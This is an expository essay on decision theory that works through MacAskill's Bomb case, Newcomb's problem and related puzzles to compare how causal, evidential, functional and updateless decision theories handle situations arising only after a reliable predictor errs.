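# Deciding after a reliable predictor has failed: logical counterfactuals and improbable worlds

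## What is the problem, and what must one know to follow it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results depend on facts the agent may not know. The main theories recommend the same acts in everyday cases, but they differ when the agent's choice is correlated with some of those facts without causing them. In the philosophical literature, this correlation usually comes from a predictor, which forecasts what the agent will do and arranges the situation accordingly. Even a very good predictor can be wrong, and decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do in a situation that would arise only if the predictor had failed.

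The case at the centre of that disagreement is Bomb, which the philosopher William MacAskill put forward in his 2019 online essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one of them. Left contains a live bomb. Taking Left sets it off, and the agent will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast the agent's choice by simulating the agent and watching what the simulation did. If she forecast Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she forecast Left, she left that box empty, so the agent could take it for free. She also left a note explaining that she forecast Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. Her failure rate, the probability that her forecast is wrong, is one in a trillion trillion (written e = 10^-24).

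MacAskill also specifies that the agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that they will never meet another agent or face another situation in which someone has predicted their actions. So nobody can defend taking Left by arguing that it might build a reputation or impress a later predictor.

Taking Right costs the agent $100 and confirms the forecast, while taking Left proves the forecast wrong, which happens once in a trillion trillion times. An agent who would take Left is therefore extremely unlikely to face this bomb, and nearly every such agent would have found Left empty and kept the $100. Should that rarity affect the choice? One might think it clearly should not, since the agent can see the bomb, and its being unlikely does not protect the agent from it. One might also think that a way of choosing that saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion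 is a good one, and that an agent should follow it even in the exception. According to MacAskill, followers of functional decision theory take Left, and followers of the older causal and evidential theories take Right.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

All of these theories start from expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For an act A and possible states of the world S, the formula is

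EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A & S)

where Σ means "add up over all the states". The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if they are going to pass the exam, and also wasted effort if they are going to fail, and who concludes that it is better not to study. The mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same either way. But the phrase "S if A" has more than one reading, and the theories disagree over which reading is the right one.

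Newcomb's problem is the standard test. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only box B. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time, so her error rate e is 0.01. It treats dollars as units of utility, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

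| | Forecast: box B only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The columns of the table show that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever the forecast was. Yet nearly everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes only box B gets a million.

### Conditioning and intervening

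There are two ways of supposing that an act takes place. Conditioning treats the act as a piece of news. The agent revises every probability as they would on learning that the act had occurred, by the rule

P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A)

which has a value only if P(A) is not zero. Intervening treats the act as a change from outside. The agent sets the act to a value, lets everything that depends on the act change accordingly, and holds the rest of the world fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(A) for this.

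*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) uses an invented medical case to show the difference between conditioning on an action and supposing that it is taken. In one study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, against 10% of people who do not. In a second, most chewers turn out to carry a certain gene. Among carriers, 89% of the chewers die and 99% of the abstainers do. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. The gene makes people like gum and makes them prone to abscesses, while gum offers everybody some protection. If we learn that a stranger chews gum and condition on that fact, our estimate of their risk of death goes up, because chewing is evidence of the gene. But if we suppose that the stranger is made to chew, with their genes left as they are, the risk goes down, by ten percentage points for a carrier and by three for anyone else.

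Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that agents should evaluate acts by conditioning. The best act is the one that would be the best news. In a slightly simplified version of Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, where x is what the agent has observed and o ranges over outcomes, an EDT agent picks the act a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent compares two expected utilities. Conditional on taking only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 at one point, but have $990,000 elsewhere.) Conditional on taking both boxes, box B is only 1% likely to be full, so the expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected utility for any failure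 rate below 0.4995, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss would be enough.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that agents should evaluate acts by intervening. What matters is what the act would bring about, and a CDT agent picks the act with the highest value of

Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

The agent's choice cannot affect a forecast already made, so the probability p that box B is full stays the same under an intervention, whichever act the agent supposes. Taking box B alone is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p, so the CDT agent can choose without knowing p.

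Each theory has a case that counts against it. In the gum case, an agent who follows the simple form of EDT avoids chewing, although chewing helps. Some defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", which says that an agent who has already noticed their own craving for gum learns nothing more about their genes by giving in to it. But Yudkowsky points out that those who accept this defence think it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The case against CDT is Newcomb's problem itself, where its followers stay poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually reply that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

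### Two calculators

Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to get both cases right, so that the agent takes one box from the predictor and also chews the gum. This requires some difference between a predictor and a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is that the predictor makes her forecast by modeling the agent's reasoning and finding out what it leads to, which a gene does not do.

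Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, an observer can be nearly certain that the other does too. No signal passes between them. They agree because they compute the same function, and only a fault in one of them could make them differ. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They extend the idea to a predictor who has an accurate model of the function without literally running it. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, the scribe's note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match does not count as subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator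 and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

An FDT agent regards their own decision as the output of a function of this kind. They do not ask what would happen if their body moved differently while the function stayed as it is. They ask what would happen if the function itself had a different output, with everything that depends on that output changing along with it. Write F(x) for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it receives observation x. The agent picks the a with the highest value of

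Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "box B only" changes both what the agent does and what the predictor very probably forecast. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the FDT agent takes one. In the gum case, the gene does not depend on the output, so the agent doesn't change the gene's probability and chews. The FDT agent therefore agrees with the EDT agent about the boxes and with the CDT agent about the gum.

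A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be so if a fixed computation had a different output. Two examples are "If 6288 + 1048 came to 3159, both calculators would display 3159" and "If my decision procedure returned Left, the simulation of me would have returned Left as well." A given function has only one output for a given input, so if the agent's procedure in fact returns Right, it returns Left on that input in no possible world. The "if" part of the conditional is therefore impossible, and philosophers call such a conditional a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula works only for an agent who already has a correct model of what depends on what.

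### What an observation does

In the ordinary Newcomb problem the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, but in Bomb the agent sees the bomb, so it matters how each theory handles an observation. EDT and CDT agents both condition on it, which means they give no further weight to possibilities that contradict it. In the FDT formula, the observation x appears only inside F(x). An FDT agent who sees x supposes a change in what their procedure returns when given x. They use the observation to identify which input they are choosing an output for, but not to rule out worlds in which they see something else.

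A variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows how much this matters. The predictor, still right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. If EDT and CDT agents see that both boxes are full, they take both, because that gets them $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

The FDT agent compares the outputs their decision procedure could return on seeing a full box. If it returns "box B only", then with probability 0.99 the predictor gets this right and fills the box, and the agent collects $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 she gets it wrong, and the agent finds box B empty, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000. The expected payoff is $990,010. If the procedure returns "both boxes", box B is full only if the predictor erred, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.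 The FDT agent therefore takes only box B and leaves the $1,000, even though they can see that box B holds the million. When they consider taking both boxes, they mostly consider worlds in which box B is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the common view favours taking both boxes here. They reply that agents who reason as FDT requires almost always see a full box, while agents who reason in the other two ways almost always see an empty one. An FDT agent who sees the million gives up $1,000 but still leaves rich, and such agents see the million 99 times in 100. Bomb is a harsher case, because the same kind of reasoning kills the agent in a situation that such agents almost never meet.

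### Acts and policies

An act is what the agent does now, such as taking Right, while a policy specifies what the agent would do in response to each observation they might make. An example of a policy is "take Right on seeing a bomb in Left, and take Left on seeing it empty". Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should calculate the expected utility of policies before any observation comes in, and then follow the best one. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where the theory began, describes the best agent as the one with "the best mapping from observations to actions", as judged by the agent's prior beliefs.

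McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the procedure in a compact form. For every possible policy f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E ranges over the ways the world might go and M(f, E) is the probability that it goes that way if the agent implements f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total. Only then does the observation x come in, and the agent does f*(x). No step in the procedure revises a probability in the light of x.

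The counterfactual mugging puzzle shows the difference this makes. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she forecasts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent starts with $100, and the coin has come up heads. An agent who conditions on heads sees a choice between having $100 and having nothing, and keeps the money. A UDT agent compares policies from the position before the toss. If the predictor is reliable, paying on heads is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100 however the coin lands. The UDT agent therefore pays, even though they know they will get nothing for it. CDT and EDT agents would also agree to pay if asked before the toss, according to the LessWrong entry, and refuse only once they have seen the coin.

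FDT and UDT are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that agents in their preferred version of FDT also choose among whole policies, which makes a difference in certain multi-agent problems but not in the problems they discuss.

### Where the problem came from

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, invented Newcomb's problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". One principle is dominance, which favours an act that does better than its rival in every state of the world. The other is to maximise expected utility, with probabilities conditional on the act. Nozick tentatively favoured taking both boxes. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he challenged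 one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the gum case, where nearly everyone follows dominance. Nozick also warned that failing to find the difference would not settle the matter.

Decision theory split in two in the following decade. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the probability of a state conditional on an act with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in print in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them with distinguishing causal from evidential decision theory, and with the terms "value", which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and "utility", which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. They also held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as cases of the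 gum type, whereas the later theories start from the premise that it does not.

Gary Drescher laid the groundwork for that denial in *Good and Real* (2006). He argues that real choice is compatible with a deterministic physical world, and he approaches the question through subjunctive reasoning, which considers what would happen if something were to occur. Yudkowsky and Soares take the transparent version of Newcomb's problem from this book.

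Wei Dai then set out the first form of UDT in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai considers a decision algorithm that can read its own source code, and asks what would logically follow if it returned one output on a given input instead of another. Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to August 13, 2009, and adds that the name "updateless decision theory" came later. In this first form, the agent chooses an output only for the input it actually receives. The version McAllister describes, in which the agent chooses among whole policies, is a later repair.

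Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* followed in 2010. It represents the decision as the output of an abstract computation that other systems may also be running, and it offers an answer to Nozick's challenge. If a CDT agent could commit to a choice before the predictor makes her forecast, they would commit to taking one box, because doing so would cause her to fill it. They would have no reason to commit to giving up gum. So Yudkowsky argues that the two problems differ in structure even by CDT's own standards.

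Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned these ideas into FDT in a 2017 paper. Academic decision theorists said little about it in public. MacAskill wrote the 2019 critique at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman, as a quick attempt to understand why many people in the online "rationality community" took FDT seriously when academic decision theorists did not. He apologises in it for being sloppier than a philosophy paper should be, and Bomb is the first case he uses against the theory.

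## Does the improbability of a situation change what the theories recommend in it?

Rarity by itself makes no difference to what CDT, EDT, FDT or UDT recommend. An agent in a one-in-a-trillion situation should do what they should do if such situations came up every week. The probability of a situation starts to affect what FDT and UDT recommend when it depends on what the agent would do in that situation. It does in Bomb, because the predictor decides whether to plant the bomb based on her forecast of the agent's choice.

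### When the probability cancels

The expected utility of a policy f, which assigns an act f(x) to each observation x, is a sum with one term per observation:

EU(f) = Σ P(x if f) × EU(f(x) given x)

Each term multiplies the probability that the agent observes x, if they have policy f, by the expected utility of what f has them do then. This is McAllister's sum for UDT, with the ways the world might go grouped by what the agent sees in them.

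Let f and g be two policies that differ only in the agent's response to one observation, r. Suppose that this response affects neither the probability of r nor anything that happens when the agent sees something else. Then all the other terms are the same for both policies and drop out of the comparison, which leaves

EU(f) − EU(g) = P(r) × (EU(f(r) given r) − EU(g(r) given r))

The bracket on the right is the comparison an agent makes after conditioning on r. Multiplying it by P(r), which is positive, can shrink the difference but cannot change its sign. So the act that is better given r also belongs to the better policy, whether P(r) is one half or 10^-24.

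Suppose someone has a lottery ticket with a one in 100 million chance of winning $1,000,000. If they win, they could invest the prize, which would be worth the full $1,000,000 to them, or buy a yacht they would seldom use, which would be worth $400,000 to them. Before the draw, a plan to invest adds one cent to the ticket's expected value, and a plan to buy the yacht adds 0.4 cents, so planning is hardly worth the trouble. After a win, the difference is $600,000. Investing is the better choice both before and after the draw, and would be at any odds. A winner who reasoned that winning was too improbable for the choice to matter would be making a mistake. A UDT agent would not make it, even though they still weight the outcomes by one in 100 million after winning.

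Statisticians rely on the same result when they look for the best way to estimate something from data. Evans's *Theory of Statistical Inference* (2026) proves that if a rule minimises the expected loss conditional on each possible data set, it also minimises the expected loss averaged over all possible data sets. MIT's *Bayes Procedures* applies this to estimates penalised by the square of their error. Statisticians can find the best estimate for each data set separately, without considering how likely that data set was. Their choice of rule does not affect which data turn up, so the probability of the data is the same whichever rule they choose.

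An argument for conditioning, which *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) credits to Brown (1976), also works this way. Judged by the probabilities someone has before learning some evidence, conditioning on it is the best way to revise those probabilities for a later decision. So choosing by the probabilities held before the observation, as UDT tells agents to do, normally leads to the same acts as choosing by the probabilities held after it. The argument holds only if the chance of getting each piece of evidence doesn't depend on how the person would respond to it.

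Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives an example of this agreement. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. The program chooses the mapping from past draws to predictions that has the highest average score, without ever revising a probability. The best mapping is the one that conditioning would produce, which is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. After one red ball the program gives 4/9. After five reds in a row, which happens in one run in 252, it gives zero. The predictions don't affect how often that history occurs, so its rarity doesn't change the best response to it.

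*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes conditioning on one's observations as usually the best policy. It adds that an agent who chooses among policies can always act as though they had conditioned, but an agent who conditions cannot always follow the best policy. When the two agents would act differently, the one who chooses among policies therefore does better, at least in expected utility calculated before any observation.

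The two can differ if either of the two assumptions behind the cancellation fails. In the counterfactual mugging, the probability of observing heads is one half whatever the agent would do. But the agent's response to heads also determines what the predictor pays them on tails, so the tails term does not drop out. In Bomb, the agent's response affects the probability of the observation.

### When the probability stays in

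A change to the lottery separates the kind of improbability that cancels from the kind that does not. Suppose the organiser forecasts what each ticket holder would do with the prize, and admits a ticket to the draw only if she forecasts that its holder would give away a tenth of the money. She is right 99% of the time. A ticket in the draw still has one chance in 100 million. The two policies are now worth

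Give: 0.99 × 10^-8 × $900,000 = 0.891 cents

Keep: 0.01 × 10^-8 × $1,000,000 = 0.01 cents

A winner who conditions on having won compares $900,000 with $1,000,000 and keeps everything, while an FDT or UDT agent gives the tenth away. The factor 10^-8, which makes winning rare, appears in both lines and cancels as before, but the factors 0.99 and 0.01 remain because they make winning 99 times rarer for agents who keep everything than for agents who give the tenth away.

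To keep such factors in the sum, an agent must choose among policies and also suppose that the forecast varies with the policy. Whether they suppose this depends on how they read the "if" in P(x if f). A CDT agent who settles on a policy for Bomb after the predictor has finished, but before looking into the boxes, cannot affect what is in Left, so they treat the probability of a bomb as a fixed number b. If L is the loss from burning, taking Left on seeing a bomb has an expected loss of b × L, and taking Right on seeing one has an expected loss of b × $100. The b cancels, and the agent settles on Right. Asked before the forecast was made, the same agent would have settled on Left, because their policy would then have been a cause of the forecast. An EDT agent settles on Left at either time, because they condition on having the policy, which is strong evidence that there is no bomb. They change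 their mind once they see the bomb.

In a case from the philosopher Schwarz, the best plan and the best act differ even though the agent observes nothing surprising. The agent can go through a left door to a transparent box with $7 in it, or through a right door to a room where they must take one of two opaque boxes, one black and one white. A psychologist has worked out which of the two the agent would take, and has put $10 in that one and nothing in the other. The agent has no idea which one that is. If they hold the contents fixed, as CDT requires, the plans "right door, black box" and "right door, white box" are each worth $5, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But if the agent went right, they would take whichever box the psychologist expected and find $10 in it, so the best act is to go right. An agent who supposes that the psychologist's forecast varies with the plan values either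 right-door plan at $10, so for them going right is both the best plan and the best act.

### Bomb

The calculation for Bomb needs a value for L, which is set by the risks the agent would run. If L is $10 million, the agent is indifferent between paying $100 and facing a 1 in 100,000 chance of burning to death. L need not be a price at which anyone would agree to certain death by burning, since there may be no such price. The calculation also assumes that the forecast is about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, although MacAskill's description leaves this open.

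CDT and EDT agents have conditioned on the bomb, so taking Left costs them L and taking Right costs them $100. They take Right if L is more than $100, regardless of the predictor's error rate e. Their choice is the same whether she fails half the time or once in a trillion trillion times.

FDT and UDT agents compare two policies. Under both of them the agent takes Left for free if it is empty.

- **Left on seeing a bomb.** With probability 1 − e the predictor forecasts this correctly and leaves the box empty, and the agent pays nothing. With probability e she errs and the agent burns. The expected cost is e × L.
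- **Right on seeing a bomb.** With probability 1 − e she forecasts this correctly and plants the bomb, and the agent pays $100. With probability e she errs and leaves the box empty, and the agent pays nothing. The expected cost is $100 × (1 − e).

The Left policy is better if e × L < $100 × (1 − e), or equivalently if L < $100 × (1 − e)/e. When e = 10^-24, that limit is about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. For an agent who puts L at $10 million, the expected cost of burning is $10^-17. Anyone who has crossed a road to save a few dollars has accepted a much higher risk of a bad death for less money.

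If we hold L at $10 million and vary the failure rate instead, the FDT agent's choice changes.

| Failure rate | Expected cost, Left policy | Expected cost, Right policy | FDT and UDT agents take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $99 | Right |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $99.999 | Right |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $99.9999 | Left |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | $10^-17 | just under $100 | Left |

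So FDT agents take the box with the bomb in it only when the predictor is reliable enough for the size of the loss. If the predictor fails once in a hundred times, an FDT agent with this value of L pays the $100, like everybody else. MacAskill chose a failure rate so low that FDT recommends Left for almost any finite value of L.

If burning to death is only finitely bad, there is always some failure rate low enough for an FDT agent to take Left. If L were infinite, e × L would be infinite for every failure rate above zero. The Right policy costs at most $100, so FDT and UDT agents would take Right however good the predictor was. But an agent who assigned an infinite L would also pay any sum to remove any chance of burning, however small. And if there were some tiny chance that their hand would slip on the way to the Right box, both policies would have an infinite expected loss and the agent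 could not rank them. Yudkowsky and Soares rule such cases out by assuming that utilities are bounded in a way that keeps every expected utility finite.

The calculation also uses e for both agents who would take Left and agents who would take Right, but a single overall failure rate does not guarantee that the predictor fails equally often with each group. For Newcomb's problem, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) explicitly makes the needed assumption that the predictor is equally likely to be right about people who take one box and people who take two. The equivalent assumption would fail for a predictor who forecasts Right for everyone. If only one person in a trillion trillion takes Left, the predictor's overall failure rate is as low as in Bomb, but the probability of the bomb is 1 under both policies. It therefore cancels, and an FDT agent takes Right.

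The case for the Left policy therefore depends on how strongly the forecast responds to the agent, and a predictor's accurate record is only indirect evidence of that. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reaches a similar result for Newcomb's problem by treating the agent's decision theory as a possible cause of the forecast. Whether CDT agents end up poorer than EDT agents depends on how much the choice of theory changes the probability of each forecast, compared with the ratio of the two prizes. If the change is too small, CDT agents earn more. In Bomb, the predictor simulates the agent, which is a reason to expect the forecast to respond strongly.

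### The transparent Newcomb problem

In the transparent Newcomb problem, box B holds the million if and only if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent may see box B full or empty, and in each case can take only box B or both boxes, so there are four policies. If the predictor fails 1% of the time, the policies are worth the following amounts.

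| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| take B only | take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| take B only | take B only | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| take both | take B only | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

Taking only box B when it is full is better by about $979,000, whatever the agent would do on seeing it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by leaving the response to an empty box as an unknown probability and showing that it does not affect the choice. (They print the last figure in the table as "$110,00".)

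An agent with the best policy sees a full box 99% of the time and gives up $1,000 by taking only that box, because the probability of a full box depends on that response. They see an empty box 1% of the time, only when the predictor got them wrong, and then take both boxes, as a CDT or EDT agent would, leaving with $1,000 instead of nothing. The predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so the agent's response to an empty box doesn't change the 1% chance of seeing one, and that chance doesn't affect which response is better. An FDT agent who knows that a predictor has failed acts differently from a CDT agent only when the forecast was about the act they are now choosing, or when something else in the problem depends on that act.

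The predictor does not have to be good for this to hold. If the agent takes both boxes on seeing box B empty, the two responses to a full box are worth the same when

(1 − e) × $1,000,000 + e × $1,000 = e × $1,001,000 + (1 − e) × $1,000

The solution is e = 999/1999, or about 0.49975, so the predictor needs to be right slightly more than 50.025% of the time. The figure is the same to three decimal places if the agent would take only box B when it sees that the box is empty. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

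Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take them to the city if they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for an agent who would pay, and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one who would not. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome gives exactly the payoffs of the transparent boxes, with arriving in the city corresponding to seeing a full box. The break-even accuracy is therefore the same 50.025%.

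That figure is so close to one half because the agent stands to gain a million and gives up only a thousand. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the break-even accuracy is one half plus half the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, so it rises as the prizes get closer in size. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a simulated version in which the best policy switches from two boxes to one at an accuracy of 0.55, which is the value the formula gives when the larger prize is ten times the smaller. The learning agents in that simulation consistently found the better policy.

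### Mechanical blackmail

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an FDT agent makes a small sacrifice in a situation that they nearly always meet. Mechanical blackmail is closer to Bomb, because the agent makes a large sacrifice in a situation that they rarely meet. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, it stops only if the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program if and only if she forecasts that the agent would pay on receiving her letter. The agent has now received the letter.

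CDT and EDT agents pay because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares start from, the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, so she predicts that these agents will pay and blackmails them. An FDT agent considers each possible response to the letter and assumes that the blackmailer would have predicted it. An agent who would pay gets the letter and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse never gets the letter and loses nothing, so the FDT agent refuses and isn't blackmailed.

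Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose that she always blackmails agents who would pay, and that with probability e she also blackmails an agent who would refuse. The policy of paying costs $1,000. The policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000. They are equally good when

e × $1,000,000 = $1,000

which gives e = 0.001, or 0.1%. If she also made mistakes about agents who would pay, and failed to blackmail them with the same probability e, the break-even rate would fall only slightly, to 0.0999%.

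At a failure rate of 0.09%, refusing has an expected cost of $900, which is $100 less than paying, so the FDT agent refuses. It refuses even when it is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer must have misjudged it. It then loses $1,000,000 that it could have kept by paying $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, saying that FDT agents choose the act with the better hypothetical, even if the result is low utility in the world the agents actually observe.

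They also say that the FDT agent pays if the failure rate is "0.011%", but this does not fit their figures. At 0.011%, refusing has an expected cost of only $110, which makes it an even better policy. They presumably meant 0.11%, where refusing has an expected cost of $1,100 and the FDT agent pays.

As in Bomb, the break-even failure rate comes from the ratio of the two losses. In an earlier blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher who is a perfect predictor threatens to release a computer virus that will cost an agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. If we instead let the researcher make mistakes about agents who would refuse, and put the damage at exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy as long as the failure rate is below two in three. The threshold is this high because giving in costs two-thirds as much as the virus would, so the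 agent has reason to refuse even when the predictor is poor.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a variant, called retro blackmail, in which the decision depends on how the agent works out what would happen if it adopted a given policy. The researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code and uses it to forecast the agent's behaviour. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A version of CDT that chooses among policies refuses to pay in the simpler problem but pays in this one. Because nothing it does now can causally affect what the researcher finds in the old code, it treats the probability of an attack as constant, and that probability cancels when it compares policies. An agent that regards its own choice and the forecast as outputs of the same function takes into account how its policy changes the probability of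 an attack, and refuses.

In FDT and UDT, the chance of failure can change the recommended action, as the 0.1% threshold shows. Suppose two FDT agents receive identical letters, one from a blackmailer who wrongly targets 0.09% of refusers and one from a blackmailer who wrongly targets 0.11%. Each can lose $1,000 or $1,000,000, and each knows that the program is running. A CDT or EDT agent would pay in both cases. The first FDT agent refuses and the second pays, because refusing has the lower expected cost only below the threshold. The agent who refuses still weights the $1,000,000 loss by 0.09% after the letter arrives, even though they believe the letter is real and do not expect the program to fail. An agent who had conditioned on the letter would give that loss its full weight. Similarly, the FDT agent in Bomb can be certain that the bomb is there and still multiply L by 10^-24, because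 that number measures how often their policy leads to a bomb. This calculation does not establish whether it is rational to keep using that number while looking at the bomb.

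## What exactly did the failed predictor predict?

The calculation that favours Left in Bomb assumes that the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to a bomb. MacAskill says that the predictor simulated the agent, but he doesn't say whether she showed the simulated agent a bomb or an empty box in Left. The boxes are open, so it must have seen one or the other, and she ran the simulation before she decided what to put there. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* noticed this ambiguity, and that on one reading even UDT recommends Right.

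### What the simulation saw

Suppose the simulation saw an empty box. Nobody pays $100 to avoid an empty box, so the simulated agent took Left, and the predictor should have left the box empty. If the real agent finds a bomb, an error occurred between running the simulation and setting up the box, which happens with probability e. That probability doesn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, because the predictor never simulated that case. The expected cost of taking Left on seeing a bomb is therefore e × L, and that of taking Right is e × $100. The e cancels, as the odds of winning did in the lottery, so UDT agents take Right like everyone else.

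If the simulation saw a bomb, then, as worked out earlier, the agent's response affects the chance of a bomb and UDT agents take Left. MacAskill relies on this reading when he explains that FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's algorithm returned Left, it would also have returned Left in the simulation. That follows only if the agent and the simulation received the same input. An FDT agent who sees a bomb supposes a change in F(x), where x is the sight of a bomb, but a simulation that saw an empty box was computing F for a different input.

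An agent might not know which of these the predictor did. Let q be the probability, before the agent looks into the boxes, that the simulation saw a bomb. The policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb has an expected cost of e × L in either case. The policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb has an expected cost of about q × $100, nearly all of it from the case where the simulation saw a bomb. If L is $10 million, Left is the better policy when q is above roughly 10^-19. So a UDT agent takes Right only if they are almost certain that the simulation saw an empty box.

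We cannot infer which reading is correct from the predictor's reliability. Her forecast determines what the agent sees, and what the agent sees can affect whether the forecast comes true. There are four policies to consider.

| If Left holds a bomb | If Left is empty | A forecast of Left | A forecast of Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| take Left | take Left | comes true | fails |
| take Right | take Left | comes true | comes true |
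| take Right | take Right | fails | comes true |
| take Left | take Right | fails | fails |

CDT and EDT agents, and presumably most people, have the policy in the second row. Whatever the predictor forecasts about them comes true. If she forecasts Left, they find an empty box and take it, and if she forecasts Right, they find a bomb and pay the $100. She could have a perfect record with such agents whether she planted a bomb for all of them or for none. Even if she misreads a simulation that took an empty Left box and forecasts Right, the agent then sees the bomb and takes Right, so the mistaken forecast comes true.

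### What will happen and what would happen

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts what will happen. She acts on her forecast but hides the result in an opaque box, so nothing the agent sees before choosing depends on the forecast. A simulated agent can therefore see exactly what the real one will see.

In other problems, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver predicts whether the agent would pay on reaching the city. If she predicts that the agent would not pay, she leaves the agent in the desert, and the agent never reaches the city. The transparent Newcomb problem and the counterfactual mugging also have predictors of this kind.

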